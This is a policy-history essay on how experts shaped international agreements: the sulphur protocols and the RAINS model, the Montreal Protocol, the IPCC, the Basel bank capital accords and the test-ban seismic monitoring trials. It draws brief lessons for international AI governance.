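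Limits followed in 1985, when 21 states signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. A change in policy by West Germany, which had resisted firm commitments in 1979, helped make this possible. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was changing the chemistry of forest soils and releasing aluminium, and newspapers published many pictures of dying trees. The German government then moved quickly to control its own emissions.

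West Germany's change of position is good evidence of the experts' influence, but the alarm behind it was partly wrong. Grennfelt and colleagues say that the reports were often exaggerated and that later surveys could not establish that acid deposits were the only cause of the damage. Experts can evidently persuade a government with a finding that later research only partly supports.

The 30% figure had no ecological basis either. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that governments took this first step without any integrated model of emissions and their effects. Every signatory complied, but critics said the cuts had little to do with preventing damage, since a tonne of sulphur does far more harm in some places than in others.

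### From chimneys to a forest

In 1988 the governments decided to base further cuts on critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposit at which long-term harm to an ecosystem is unlikely. Critical loads depend heavily on the soil, and each country mapped its own, using manuals that the Netherlands had prepared.

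Negotiators used a computer model called RAINS to turn these maps into targets. It was developed at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, which scientific organisations from both sides of the Cold War had founded in 1972. The model links emissions, their transport through the air, critical loads and the cost of pollution controls.

A small invented example shows how the calculation works. Country A emits 500,000 tonnes of sulphur a year and its neighbour B emits 100,000. B has a forest of one million hectares, on which 2% of A's sulphur and 10% of B's comes down. The forest therefore receives

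0.02 × 500,000 + 0.10 × 100,000 = 20,000 tonnes a year,

or 20 kilograms per hectare. Suppose its critical load is 12 kilograms. Suppose also that cutting emissions costs $500 a tonne in A and $1,000 a tonne in B, and that B can cut by 60% at most.

| Plan | Deposit on the forest, kg per hectare | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut 30% | 14 | $75 million | $30 million | $105 million |
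| Both cut 40% | 12 | $100 million | $40 million | $140 million |
| A cuts 20%, B cuts 60% | 12 | $50 million | $60 million | $110 million |

The equal cut of 30% costs $105 million and leaves the forest above its critical load. The unequal plan costs $5 million more and protects the forest. Removing a tonne costs twice as much in B as in A, but a tonne emitted in B is five times as likely to land on the forest. Keeping one tonne off the forest therefore costs $10,000 in B and $25,000 in A.

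But under the cheapest plan, B pays $20 million more than it would under equal 40% cuts, even though half the sulphur in its forest comes from A. Experts can show both governments the size of this conflict, but the governments have to negotiate who should pay. A could compensate B and still be better off.

The answer also depends on the transport estimate. If 3% rather than 2% of A's sulphur reaches the forest, the trees will still receive 16 kilograms per hectare after both countries have made the cheapest set of cuts. Suutari, Amann and colleagues (2001), in *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, later analysed how such uncertainties affect the results of RAINS.

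For the 1994 sulphur protocol, RAINS made this kind of calculation for the whole of Europe. Reducing deposits to the critical load everywhere would have been too expensive, so negotiators aimed to close about 60% of the gap between the two, with a different ceiling for each country. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes the protocol as the first major environmental agreement with a computer model at the centre of its negotiations. IIASA has an obvious interest in that claim, but the model's use is well documented, and it is hard to see how negotiators could have derived separate national ceilings from ecological maps without a similar tool.

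The protocols' effect on air pollution is harder to assess. European sulphur emissions have fallen by 80% or more since their peak, but in Eastern Europe they did not drop substantially until around 1990, when communist governments and much of heavy industry collapsed for reasons unrelated to the protocols.

### Ozone: acting before the cause was settled

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres above the ground. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

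Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. When treaty talks began in the early 1980s, these countries proposed extending the ban worldwide. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed what would cost it least, and they failed to agree. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and information exchange but required no cuts in CFCs.

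Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%, a drop no model had predicted. Even so, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that during the next round of talks few observers expected governments to agree on strong controls. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and tightened it in London in June 1990.

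| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | freeze at the 1986 level, then cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 | cuts of 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | freeze at the 1986 level from 1992 | cut of 50% by 1995, phase-out by 2000 except for essential uses |
| Carbon tetrachloride | no limit | phase-out by 2000 |
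| Methyl chloroform (a solvent) | no limit | phase-out by 2005 |

Ministers signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole, although people often say that scientists agreed first and governments then acted. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected a change in air circulation or the effects of the solar cycle. A research aircraft was collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica in the month of the signing, and the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions.

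Scientists broadly agreed that chlorine from CFCs was accumulating and would eventually reduce ozone, but their estimates of the loss kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that eventual depletion would be about 16%, and in 1984 it estimated 2–4%. Governments therefore acted on a shared view that the risk existed, although its size was disputed. In *Ozone and climate*, Grundmann compared ozone with climate change and concluded that ambitious political goals do not require scientific consensus. That seems right if consensus means agreement about causes and amounts, but it is less clear that the treaty would have been possible without agreement on the basic chemistry.

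American companies that made CFCs had their own reasons to support a treaty. DuPont had about a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, DuPont identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. In 1986 an American industry group endorsed international limits. American firms feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them alone, and a treaty would also bind their European competitors.

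Industry interest explains much of what happened in 1987 but less of what followed. In early 1988 DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out of CFCs. In March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing suggests that the panel's findings influenced the decision, although the company may have been waiting for a good moment to sell substitutes.

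The problem was also easier than the race described earlier. American officials expected the treaty's benefits to the United States, mainly fewer skin cancers, to be worth many times its cost. Only a small number of companies made CFCs, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join.

The Montreal Protocol's rules gave scientists a regular way to change it. Members had to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Separate panels covered atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The 1989 technology panel included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which substitutes worked in practice and had less reason than CFC producers to defend the chemicals. The panel found that users could eliminate nearly all of their CFC use by 2000.

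Members could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of those chemicals. Such a change bound every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which each government had to ratify. Unlike the test ban negotiators of 1958, the ozone negotiators expected the numbers to change and agreed beforehand how to respond.

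### Climate: from six scientists to a panel of governments

UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, hoped to do the same for climate. In October 1985, scientists meeting at Villach, Austria, concluded that the next century would bring greater warming than any in human history. They attended in a personal capacity, and most came from rich countries. On their advice, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions each named two members to an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986.

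The six members were distinguished, but the group had no budget and did not have to report to any government. One of them, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, said it had "no money and no muscle" (quoted in Agrawala, 1997, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*). A private foundation paid for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed that governments hold warming to 0.1°C per decade. A conference in Toronto in June 1988 called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Agrawala thought the scientific basis for a single global threshold was weak, and that deciding how much warming is tolerable was a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make.

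By then a replacement was on its way. Tolba had written to the US secretary of state urging action, and American agencies disagreed about how to reply. The Department of Energy objected to the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted an official assessment first. The White House thought the evidence was too weak to justify expensive policies. All of them could accept an assessment run by governments, since it would delay decisions while making an eventual treaty easier to negotiate. Some in Washington and at the WMO reportedly also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling climate policy as he had controlled the ozone talks.

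The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are states, first met in November 1988. Some organisers of AI assessments later took it as a model. The WMO's executive council had asked for an intergovernmental body in mid-1987, a year before the Toronto conference and the hot American summer that are often credited with prompting it. Britain chaired the working group on climate science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts, and the United States the one on policy responses. Skodvin writes in *Origin and Design* that the United States reportedly used its chair to argue that there was no urgent need for further action. She also suggests that the policy group may have shielded the scientific work by giving governments somewhere else to argue about policy.

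### How governments approve the science

Scientists write the IPCC's chapters, which outside experts and then governments review. Under the panel's procedures (IPCC 2018), governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed them line by line. They do discuss the short summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on every sentence. The two texts must be consistent, so the chapters can be changed after acceptance if necessary to match the summary (IPCC 2024).

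The practice began with the first report in 1990, and the panel wrote it into its rules in June 1993. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024) describes the early sessions. The science group's meeting, with delegates from 35 countries, was collegial. National interests were much more visible at the final session on the whole report, in Sweden. During the approvals, the United States wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet Union wanted to mention possible benefits for farming, and Brazil contested the figures on tropical deforestation. Lobbyists for fossil fuel companies and environmental groups could also propose wording. The final session ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other.

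The scientists attend the sessions and judge whether a proposed change fits the underlying report. Hughes found that this limits what governments can rewrite, but does not always stop them from making a sentence vaguer or removing it. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened a summary in 2023.

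Governments can also catch questionable judgements by the experts. In July 1995, governments at a plenary session refused to approve the economics group's report. One chapter had valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones, and its writers had been free to ignore reviewers who objected.

This arrangement brought in many more countries. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD attended the panel's first session in 1988, but 48 were taking part by 1990 and 98 by 1995. Bolin argued that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and officials had played no part. Jean Ripert, who chaired the treaty negotiations, believed that the panel had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. He thought this was key to the signing of the UN climate convention in 1992. Ripert was in a good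 position to know, although this is one chairman's recollection.

With governments approving its summaries line by line, the panel could no longer say quickly and bluntly what it thought they should do, and its critics could now call the summaries political. But line-by-line approval did not hide the scale of the problem. In the summary of climate science that governments approved in 1990, the panel stated that holding carbon dioxide at its existing concentration would require an immediate cut of more than 60% in emissions from human activities. The approval process is therefore hard to blame for the weakness of the 1992 convention, under which industrialised countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels but were not obliged to do so.

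Agrawala judged that climate science in 1985 was probably at least as strong as ozone science at the time of the Vienna Convention. But several influential governments already favoured an ozone treaty when those talks began, and replacing CFCs did not mean rebuilding the world's energy supply. An independent panel would probably have written a sharper summary of climate science in 1990, but that seems unlikely to have produced a stronger treaty. The United States refused to accept a binding target in 1992, and the other governments gave way to keep it in the convention.

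## Bank supervisors and the Basel capital rules, 1974 to 2026

Bank supervisors, unlike climate scientists, largely did not need diplomats to turn their conclusions into obligations, because they already had power over the banks in their own countries. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where they meet, has no legal authority. Its charter states that its conclusions "do not have, and were never intended to have, legal force", as the legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner points out in *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of precedents for AI that Microsoft commissioned. Still, virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted the committee's 1988 rules on how much capital a bank must hold.

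### The Herstatt failure and the first agreement

On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a fairly small private bank that had fraudulently hidden its losses. They closed it at four in the afternoon, as they normally did with insolvent domestic banks. It was still mid-morning in New York, and Herstatt had not yet paid out the dollars it owed that day. Other banks had sold it $620 million worth of European and Asian currencies, and they became creditors in a bankruptcy that took more than thirty years to conclude.

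The damage spread far beyond those banks. Trading between the German mark and the dollar nearly stopped for several weeks, according to *International Coordination of Financial Supervision* (Herring, 2017). Nobody knew which banks had lost money, so lenders withdrew credit from any that looked weak. The German central bank had not consulted its counterparts abroad.

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich countries, created the committee at the end of that year. When it first met, in February 1975, most of the supervisors were meeting their foreign counterparts for the first time. They disagreed about basic matters, including what counted as capital and whether inspectors should visit banks in person.

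Their first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided up the supervision of foreign branches and subsidiaries. The home country would mainly watch solvency, meaning whether a bank's assets exceed its debts. The host country would mainly watch liquidity, meaning whether the bank has enough cash to pay its debts as they come due. The two countries were to share information, which several countries could do only after changing their secrecy laws. The Concordat did not settle which central bank would rescue a failing international bank.

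The Concordat also left gaps that banks could use. When Italy's Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, its Luxembourg holding company had raised more than half a billion dollars from other banks. Luxembourg did not consider the company a bank, and the country's secrecy laws kept the Italian authorities from examining it. The committee tightened the Concordat in 1983, but the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which failed in 1991, still escaped proper supervision for most of its existence.

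In 1992 the committee went further and expected host countries to act if they were not satisfied that a foreign bank had competent supervision at home. They could restrict the bank's business or ban it. This sanction did not depend on the home country's cooperation, which was often slow. In the mid-1990s, for example, Japanese authorities waited two months before telling their American counterparts about a trader's hidden losses at a Japanese bank's New York branch, although both countries were founding members of the committee.

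### How the 8% rule worked

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital, which is its owners' money plus some similar funds, absorbs losses before depositors do. A bank that makes $100 million of loans with $8 million of capital can lose $8 million and still repay everyone else.

The committee's accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), tied required capital to the type of borrower. A bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight, added up the results, and had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of the total. At least half of that capital had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' equity and published reserves.

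| Loan of $100 million | Risk weight | Weighted amount | Minimum capital | Core capital, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a private company | 100% | $100 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| Secured on homes | 50% | $50 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| To a rich country's government | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A bank with all three loans would need $12 million of capital, or 4% of the $300 million it had lent. "Rich country" here meant roughly an OECD member. National supervisors could apply a small weight to government debt instead of zero.

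The rule was crude. The committee itself called some of the weights broad-brush judgements, and it explained the 8% figure only by referring to consultations and preliminary testing. In this respect the rule resembled the 30% sulphur cut of 1985. But a supervisor, or anyone else with a bank's accounts, could calculate the requirement.

It also gave banks a reason to take more risk within each category. Suppose a safe company pays 1 percentage point more than the bank's own borrowing costs, and a heavily indebted start-up pays 3 points more. The bank must hold $8 million of capital against a $100 million loan to either. The safe loan earns $1 million a year on that capital and the risky one earns $3 million, as long as the start-up keeps paying.

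### Shared learning and American pressure

Supervisors disagreed about the meaning of capital in 1975 but had agreed on a formula by 1988. One explanation is that they learned from each other. In the early 1980s, most European members of the committee already weighted loans by risk, while the United States, Japan, Canada and Italy compared capital with total assets, regardless of risk.

Two developments weakened the case for the simpler method. Banks were doing more business that did not appear on their balance sheets, such as guaranteeing other firms' debts, and a ratio based on total assets ignored it. In 1984 the American bank Continental Illinois collapsed even though its ratio was 5.8%, relatively high at the time. The committee set up a working group that year to study off-balance-sheet business, and by early 1986 the group had produced common definitions and a ranking of the risks.

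Some officials changed their minds. William Seidman, who ran the American deposit insurance agency, had opposed risk weights as too complicated and likely to distort lending. He later accepted them and publicly thanked the Bank of England for sharing its analysis. Japanese officials studied the British method and used risk weights in their own guidelines in 1986. These changes came before the United States and Britain announced a joint proposal, which is good evidence that the committee's work spread the method of measurement.

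But agreement on a method did not oblige any bank to hold more capital. The pressure for a common minimum came largely from American politics. By the early 1980s the nine largest American banks had lent the equivalent of 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not service their debts. Congress agreed to contribute $8.4 billion to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to the debtor countries, but wanted the banks to hold more capital in return. The banks objected that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, would take their business. As Oatley recounts in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, Congress then linked higher requirements at home to an international agreement.

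The committee found it hard to reach an agreement. Herring credits the breakthrough to a meeting between Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Robin Leigh-Pemberton, governor of the Bank of England. On 8 January 1987 the two countries published a joint proposal with five risk weights, which were the same as the later Basel weights except that one was 25% instead of 20%. In its notice, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the Bank of England announced that a common minimum would apply to all banks in both countries, and hoped that others, "notably Japan", would follow. The two countries then held talks with Japan, and the whole committee issued a proposal in December.

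Oatley and Nabors (1998) argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese to American banks and that the accord offered no joint gains. In their account, agreement came only after the United States had used its financial market power to remove the status quo as an option.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old rules are worth 4 to Japan and a common standard is worth 2. Japan would refuse the standard. Now suppose that Japanese banks must meet the Anglo-American rules in London and New York anyway, so staying outside the agreement is worth only 1. Japan would now sign, although it would be worse off than under the old rules. A unanimous agreement is therefore weak evidence that every member gained from it.

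The case for coercion is plausible but has some problems. The joint proposal did not yet set a minimum ratio (Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve Board, 1987), so other countries still had something to negotiate. The proposal also drew on two years of work in the Basel committee, according to the Bank of England's notice.

Japan's banks also obtained a valuable concession. They had large shareholdings that they had bought long ago and still recorded at the purchase price. The accord let a bank count 45% of the unrecorded gain as supplementary capital, up to the amount of its core capital. A bank that had paid $1 billion for shares now worth $3 billion could count $900 million. The concession was risky. If the shares fell to $2 billion, the bank could count only $450 million, and the lost capital would have supported about $5.6 billion of lending to companies. Japanese share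 prices fell steeply after 1989.

Japanese regulators may have welcomed outside pressure. Since 1954 the finance ministry had told banks to hold capital equal to 10% of deposits, but the large city banks averaged about 6% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 3% in the early 1980s. In 1981 the ministry tried to put capital requirements into law, but the banks lobbied the ruling party, which removed the provision. Herring observes that negotiators sometimes accept an international standard because it strengthens their position at home.

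*Between power and purpose* (Kapstein, 1992) probably gives the most balanced account. Kapstein argued that the accord came about because the United States and Britain wanted the same thing and were powerful enough to get it. The central bankers agreed that the failure of one international bank could cause a catastrophe, but they did not at first agree on what to do about it, and Kapstein did not argue that they were an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The committee's technical work seems to explain how the accord measured risk, while American and British pressure explains why there was a common minimum as early as 1988.

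### How national law made the accord binding

The members stated that their national authorities intended to apply the accord, which no legislature ratified as a treaty. In the United States, four agencies issued regulations in 1989 under their existing powers. The European Community was preparing a parallel law for all its banks, including those with no international business. Once such rules were in place, a bank that had too little capital was breaking its own country's rules, and its supervisor could inspect it and restrict its activities.

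Banks had until the end of 1992 to meet the minimum. In September 1993 the committee announced that all banks in the Group of Ten countries with significant international business met it. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard. Many had no seat on the committee but had reason to adopt its rules because their banks wanted to operate in New York and London. A 1991 American law, for instance, ordered the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to compare the capital standards of foreign banks in the United States with the Basel and American ones. The IMF and the World Bank later began to assess countries against the committee's principles of supervision, so governments had to justify any differences.

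The same reliance on national law made the rules uneven. The accord did not harmonise accounting or enforcement, so a bank in a lenient country could report a healthy ratio by delaying its recognition of bad loans. Verdier thought networks could not control this kind of domestic pressure to relax a common standard.

Banks also found ways to hold less capital while keeping the risk, commonly by turning loans into securities and selling them. Buyers would take only good loans at an acceptable price, so the weaker ones tended to stay with the bank, which still needed to hold only 8% capital against them. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used to avoid the capital rules in this way amounted to more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

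### Basel II and the question of capture

By the late 1990s the supervisors wanted weights that matched risk more closely. They had already allowed banks, from the end of 1997, to use their own statistical models to calculate capital for trading losses. Basel II, which the committee published in June 2004 after almost six years of work, extended this idea to ordinary loans. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, in the most advanced version, how much it would lose on a default. The committee's formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement.

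This gave the regulated banks control over much of the evidence. Under the 1988 rules, every $100 million loan to a company required $8 million of capital. Under Basel II, if one bank's model produced a risk weight of 40% for a borrower and another's produced 80% for the same borrower, the first bank would need $3.2 million and the second $6.4 million. An outsider could not easily tell whether the first bank knew the borrower better or was just more optimistic. The essentials of the 1988 accord fitted on a postcard, but Herring reports a calculation by Andrew Haldane, a Bank of England official, that a large bank under Basel II might need more than 200 million computations to find its required capital.

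The political scientist Ranjit Lall argued in 2012 that the largest international banks had captured the committee. He said they learned about the agenda early, had close contacts with the regulators, and shaped the proposals before smaller banks and those from developing countries could respond. He compared what different groups had wanted with what they got, and pointed to trial calculations in which big banks using the most advanced models had lower capital requirements. Skinner argues that special interests can gain influence more easily because outsiders find it hard to learn who sits on the committee's working groups.

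Kevin Young, also a political scientist, replied in the same year that this exaggerated the banks' power. Using archives and interviews, he found that the industry had extensive access to the committee but often failed to get its way. The capital charge for operational risk (losses from fraud, computer failures and similar causes) fits his argument. The Financial Services Roundtable, an American industry group, warned the committee that the charge could drive business out of banks and into riskier affiliates, according to GlobalCapital's *Banks May Flee Capital Rule By Moving Activities Outside*, but the committee still adopted a charge.

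The same letter shows that the industry was divided. The Roundtable wrote that banks' internal models of credit risk were "simply not ready for use as a regulatory capital standard", while many of the more sophisticated banks wanted supervisors to accept such models in full. The committee kept control of the formula but gave these banks much more of what they wanted than the sceptics thought wise.

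Young's evidence counts against the idea that banks dictated Basel II. But a lobby can lose most of its requests and still win the most important one, which here was probably the use of internal models. The effect of lobbying is also hard to separate from honest agreement. Many supervisors believed that better risk measurement would make banks safer, and the people who knew most about the models worked for the banks. A committee that shared the banks' confidence in their models might have written similar rules without any pressure.

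### What the 2008 crisis showed

Banks entered the financial crisis with too little cash and too little capital for the size of their business. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which houses the committee's offices, writes in its *History of the Basel Committee* that a wide range of stakeholders "lost faith" in the ratios that banks reported. The committee's own studies found worrying variation in how banks calculated their weighted assets.

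This was a serious failure of the model-based approach, but it does not show that Basel II caused the crisis. Countries adopted Basel II at different times, and American commercial banks were still under versions of the 1988 accord when the crisis began. That accord had weaknesses too, including its low risk weight on mortgages and the incentive it gave banks to move loans off their balance sheets.

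The five largest American investment banks provide a more direct test. In the early 2000s the European Union threatened to make them form European holding companies unless a competent authority supervised each group as a whole. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had never done this kind of work, began doing it in 2004 and applied capital rules similar to Basel II. Herring writes that the five banks then found they had more capital than the rules required and quickly increased their borrowing, though he notes that other scholars disagree about how much the rule change mattered. By the end of 2008 one had gone bankrupt, two had merged with other banks under pressure, and two had converted to bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The threat to market access had brought the firms under supervision, but the supervision was poor.

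### Basel III and its adoption

The committee published the first version of Basel III in December 2010. It required banks to hold more capital, and more of that capital as shareholders' equity. Banks also had to build up extra equity in good times or face limits on dividends and bonuses. They had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. The largest banks, whose failure could damage the whole system, needed still more capital.

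Two other changes limited the banks' discretion over risk weights. The first is a leverage ratio of 3%, which ignores the weights. Under this rule, a bank that lends $100 million to a rich country's government needs $3 million of capital for the loan, where the 1988 accord required none. The second, which the committee added in 2017, is a floor under the models' results. A bank's total weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard method requires $8 billion of capital and the bank's models require $4 billion, the bank needs $5.8 billion.

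The committee also began to check its members' rules. Between 2012 and 2016, teams from other countries reviewed how every member had applied the capital standards, and many governments corrected their rules during the process. But the reviewers could only publish their findings. In 2014 they graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because of its lenient treatment of loans to smaller businesses, which the EU kept.

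Adoption of the 2017 package has been slow. The European Union began to apply most of it in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risk, and Britain moved its starting date to January 2027. In the United States, where banks fought an earlier draft, the rules were still only proposed around mid-2026. The proposal would require the American holding companies of foreign banks to comply in the same way as domestic ones, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. The United States had pushed hardest for a common standard in 1987, but it was among the last members still to finish adopting the 2017 package, and no other member could make it move faster.

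### Which conditions hold for AI

The Basel route depended on national supervisors who existed before the committee did. They could inspect a bank's books, order it to raise capital and, in the worst case, close it. Most AI safety institutes have no comparable power over AI developers. They can agree on a good test, but in most countries the legislature would have to pass a law before failing it had consequences. The European Union's AI rules are a partial exception.

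The threat of exclusion from major markets also gave foreign governments a reason to apply the rules at home, even if they disliked them. An international bank needs dollars, and for most of this period it could hardly compete without access to New York and London. AI companies want access to large foreign markets too, so a similar threat could affect the products they sell. It would be much weaker against a model that a company uses only internally or a government uses for military purposes. Developers in the United States and China also have very large home markets, and anyone can download a model with publicly available weights without asking a regulator in their own country.

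AI seems to meet some of Herring's conditions for successful cooperation better than banking did. One is that only a few countries need to agree. The committee's founding members accounted for about 90% of international banking, and the most capable AI models come from even fewer countries. Securities regulators, whose organisation covers more than 115 jurisdictions, have found cooperation harder. But the two countries that matter most in AI are strategic rivals, whereas the United States, Britain and Japan were allies in 1987.

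Another condition is agreement about what different policies would achieve. Herring compares banking with public health, where governments shared the goal of stopping epidemics but took nearly a century to cooperate fully because they disagreed about which measures worked. Every founding member of the Basel Committee already regulated bank capital in some form and saw it as protection against losses. No AI measurement is yet as widely accepted. The 1988 accord suggests that a first measure can be useful even if it is quite rough, provided supervisors can check it themselves.

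That proviso matters a lot for AI, because developers run many of the tests on their own models and control access to the rest. Supervisors accepted banks' internal models, reasoning that the banks understood their own risks best, and then spent years trying to limit the consequences. An AI agreement that relied on companies' own safety evaluations would start with the same weakness, and would probably need an equivalent of the leverage ratio, a simple limit that does not depend on the company's judgement.

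## Seismologists and the complete nuclear test ban, 1976 to 1996

The seismologists who began meeting in Geneva in August 1976 had none of the bank supervisors' authority. Nobody had to follow their conclusions, and they had no treaty to serve. Over the next twenty years, their Group of Scientific Experts designed a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear explosions and rehearsed it in three large trials. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, adopted much of the design. This is probably the best example of experts preparing a treaty's verification before governments negotiated it.

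### A mandate to design a system

The Geneva disarmament conference created the group on 22 July 1976 and asked it to specify an international monitoring system, with a network of stations, the means of sending their data, and centres that would use the data to detect, locate and identify seismic events. Governments appointed the members. North and Stead note in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the group worked by consensus, so every report and procedure needed unanimous agreement.

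The group's mandate did not cover whether a test ban was wise or how much secret testing a government could tolerate. The second question had troubled the experts of 1958, but the later group mostly avoided it. Its members still disagreed about how far to stay out of politics. In a progress report published by the Conference on Disarmament (1986), as the Geneva conference was by then called, some delegations said the group's work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty. Others replied that such matters were outside its technical responsibilities.

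Both Cold War blocs took part. Console, who was a member, lists 27 countries that attended at least one of the first four sessions, including the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and all six of its Warsaw Pact allies, India and Pakistan. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined within a year, and China was attending by 1986. Both chairmen were Swedish. Ulf Ericsson served until his death in 1982, and was succeeded by Ola Dahlman, one of the two researchers who had pressed for a permanent group.

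The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated on a complete ban from 1977 to 1980, during the first years of the Group of Scientific Experts. The group's 1979 mandate referred to a treaty with a protocol on peaceful nuclear explosions, the form those three governments were discussing. The talks then lapsed, and in 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume them. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing from the London research organisation VERTIC, says governments had little or no interest in a complete ban when they set up the group, but that description fits the early 1980s better than the group's first years.

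The group carried on because its mandate did not depend on the talks. Dahlman later concluded that technical preparation can begin before governments have committed to negotiate. He also thought the formal link to the conference mattered because it allowed governments to pay for stations and tests as well as for travel to meetings.

### Brief measurements and full recordings

In March 1978 the group proposed a network of more than 50 stations. The stations would send data to a few international data centres over the telecommunications system that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) already ran for weather services.

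The experts divided the data into two levels. For Level I, an analyst at each station would measure every signal and routinely report a few numbers, such as its arrival time, its size and the time between its peaks. Level II was mainly the waveform, the full recording of how the ground moved. Stations would send waveforms only on request, for events of particular interest.

Slow communications were one reason for the division. Telex lines of the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second, so a message of 1,100 characters took about two minutes to send. Five minutes of recording from a single instrument, at 20 readings a second and 16 bits a reading, took 20 minutes.

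The brief measurements are enough to locate an event. Seismic waves reach nearby stations before distant ones, so a data centre can search for the latitude, longitude, depth and time that best fit all the arrivals. Because there are four unknowns, the centre needs at least four arrival times, or three if it assumes the event was near the surface. The size of the signals gives the magnitude.

Waveforms are more useful for telling earthquakes from explosions. Some of the energy from a deep earthquake bounces off the surface above and reaches a distant station slightly later than the direct wave. For an earthquake 30 kilometres down, in rock that carries waves at 6 kilometres a second, the delay is about 10 seconds. Nobody can bury a bomb anywhere near that deep, so a clear echo with this delay rules out an explosion. An analyst can look for the echo in the full recording, but a few numbers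 from each station may not reveal it.

Each participating government was to collect data from its own stations and send them to the international centres, later through a national data centre. This allowed governments the secrecy they wanted, but it also gave them control over access to the evidence. They chose which stations took part and could withhold a recording or, in principle, alter it.

### Three trials

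| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 15 October to 14 December | 42 days from 22 April | continuous from 1 January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Stations | 75 in 37 countries | 60 in 34 countries | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary in 49 countries, by August 1996 |
| International data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | one, in Arlington, Virginia |
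| Data | brief measurements | brief measurements and sections of waveform | continuous waveforms from primary stations, sections on request from auxiliary ones |
| Approximate volume | 3 megabytes | 500 megabytes | 1 million megabytes a year |

The 1984 trial mainly tested whether the messages would arrive. The group's report on it, *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), gives a success rate of 74% at first and 83% after stations resent missing messages. At least one centre received 89% of the data from stations in the northern hemisphere but only 44% from those in the southern hemisphere. A planned fourth centre in Lima could not open fully, partly because the lines to Peru could not carry the traffic.

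A gap this large could easily hide a test. Suppose that four stations record an explosion, that a centre needs any three of their reports to locate it, and that reports get lost independently of one another. If each report has an 89% chance of arriving, the centre can locate the explosion about 94% of the time. If each has a 44% chance, the centre can locate it about 23% of the time, even though the instruments worked perfectly in both cases.

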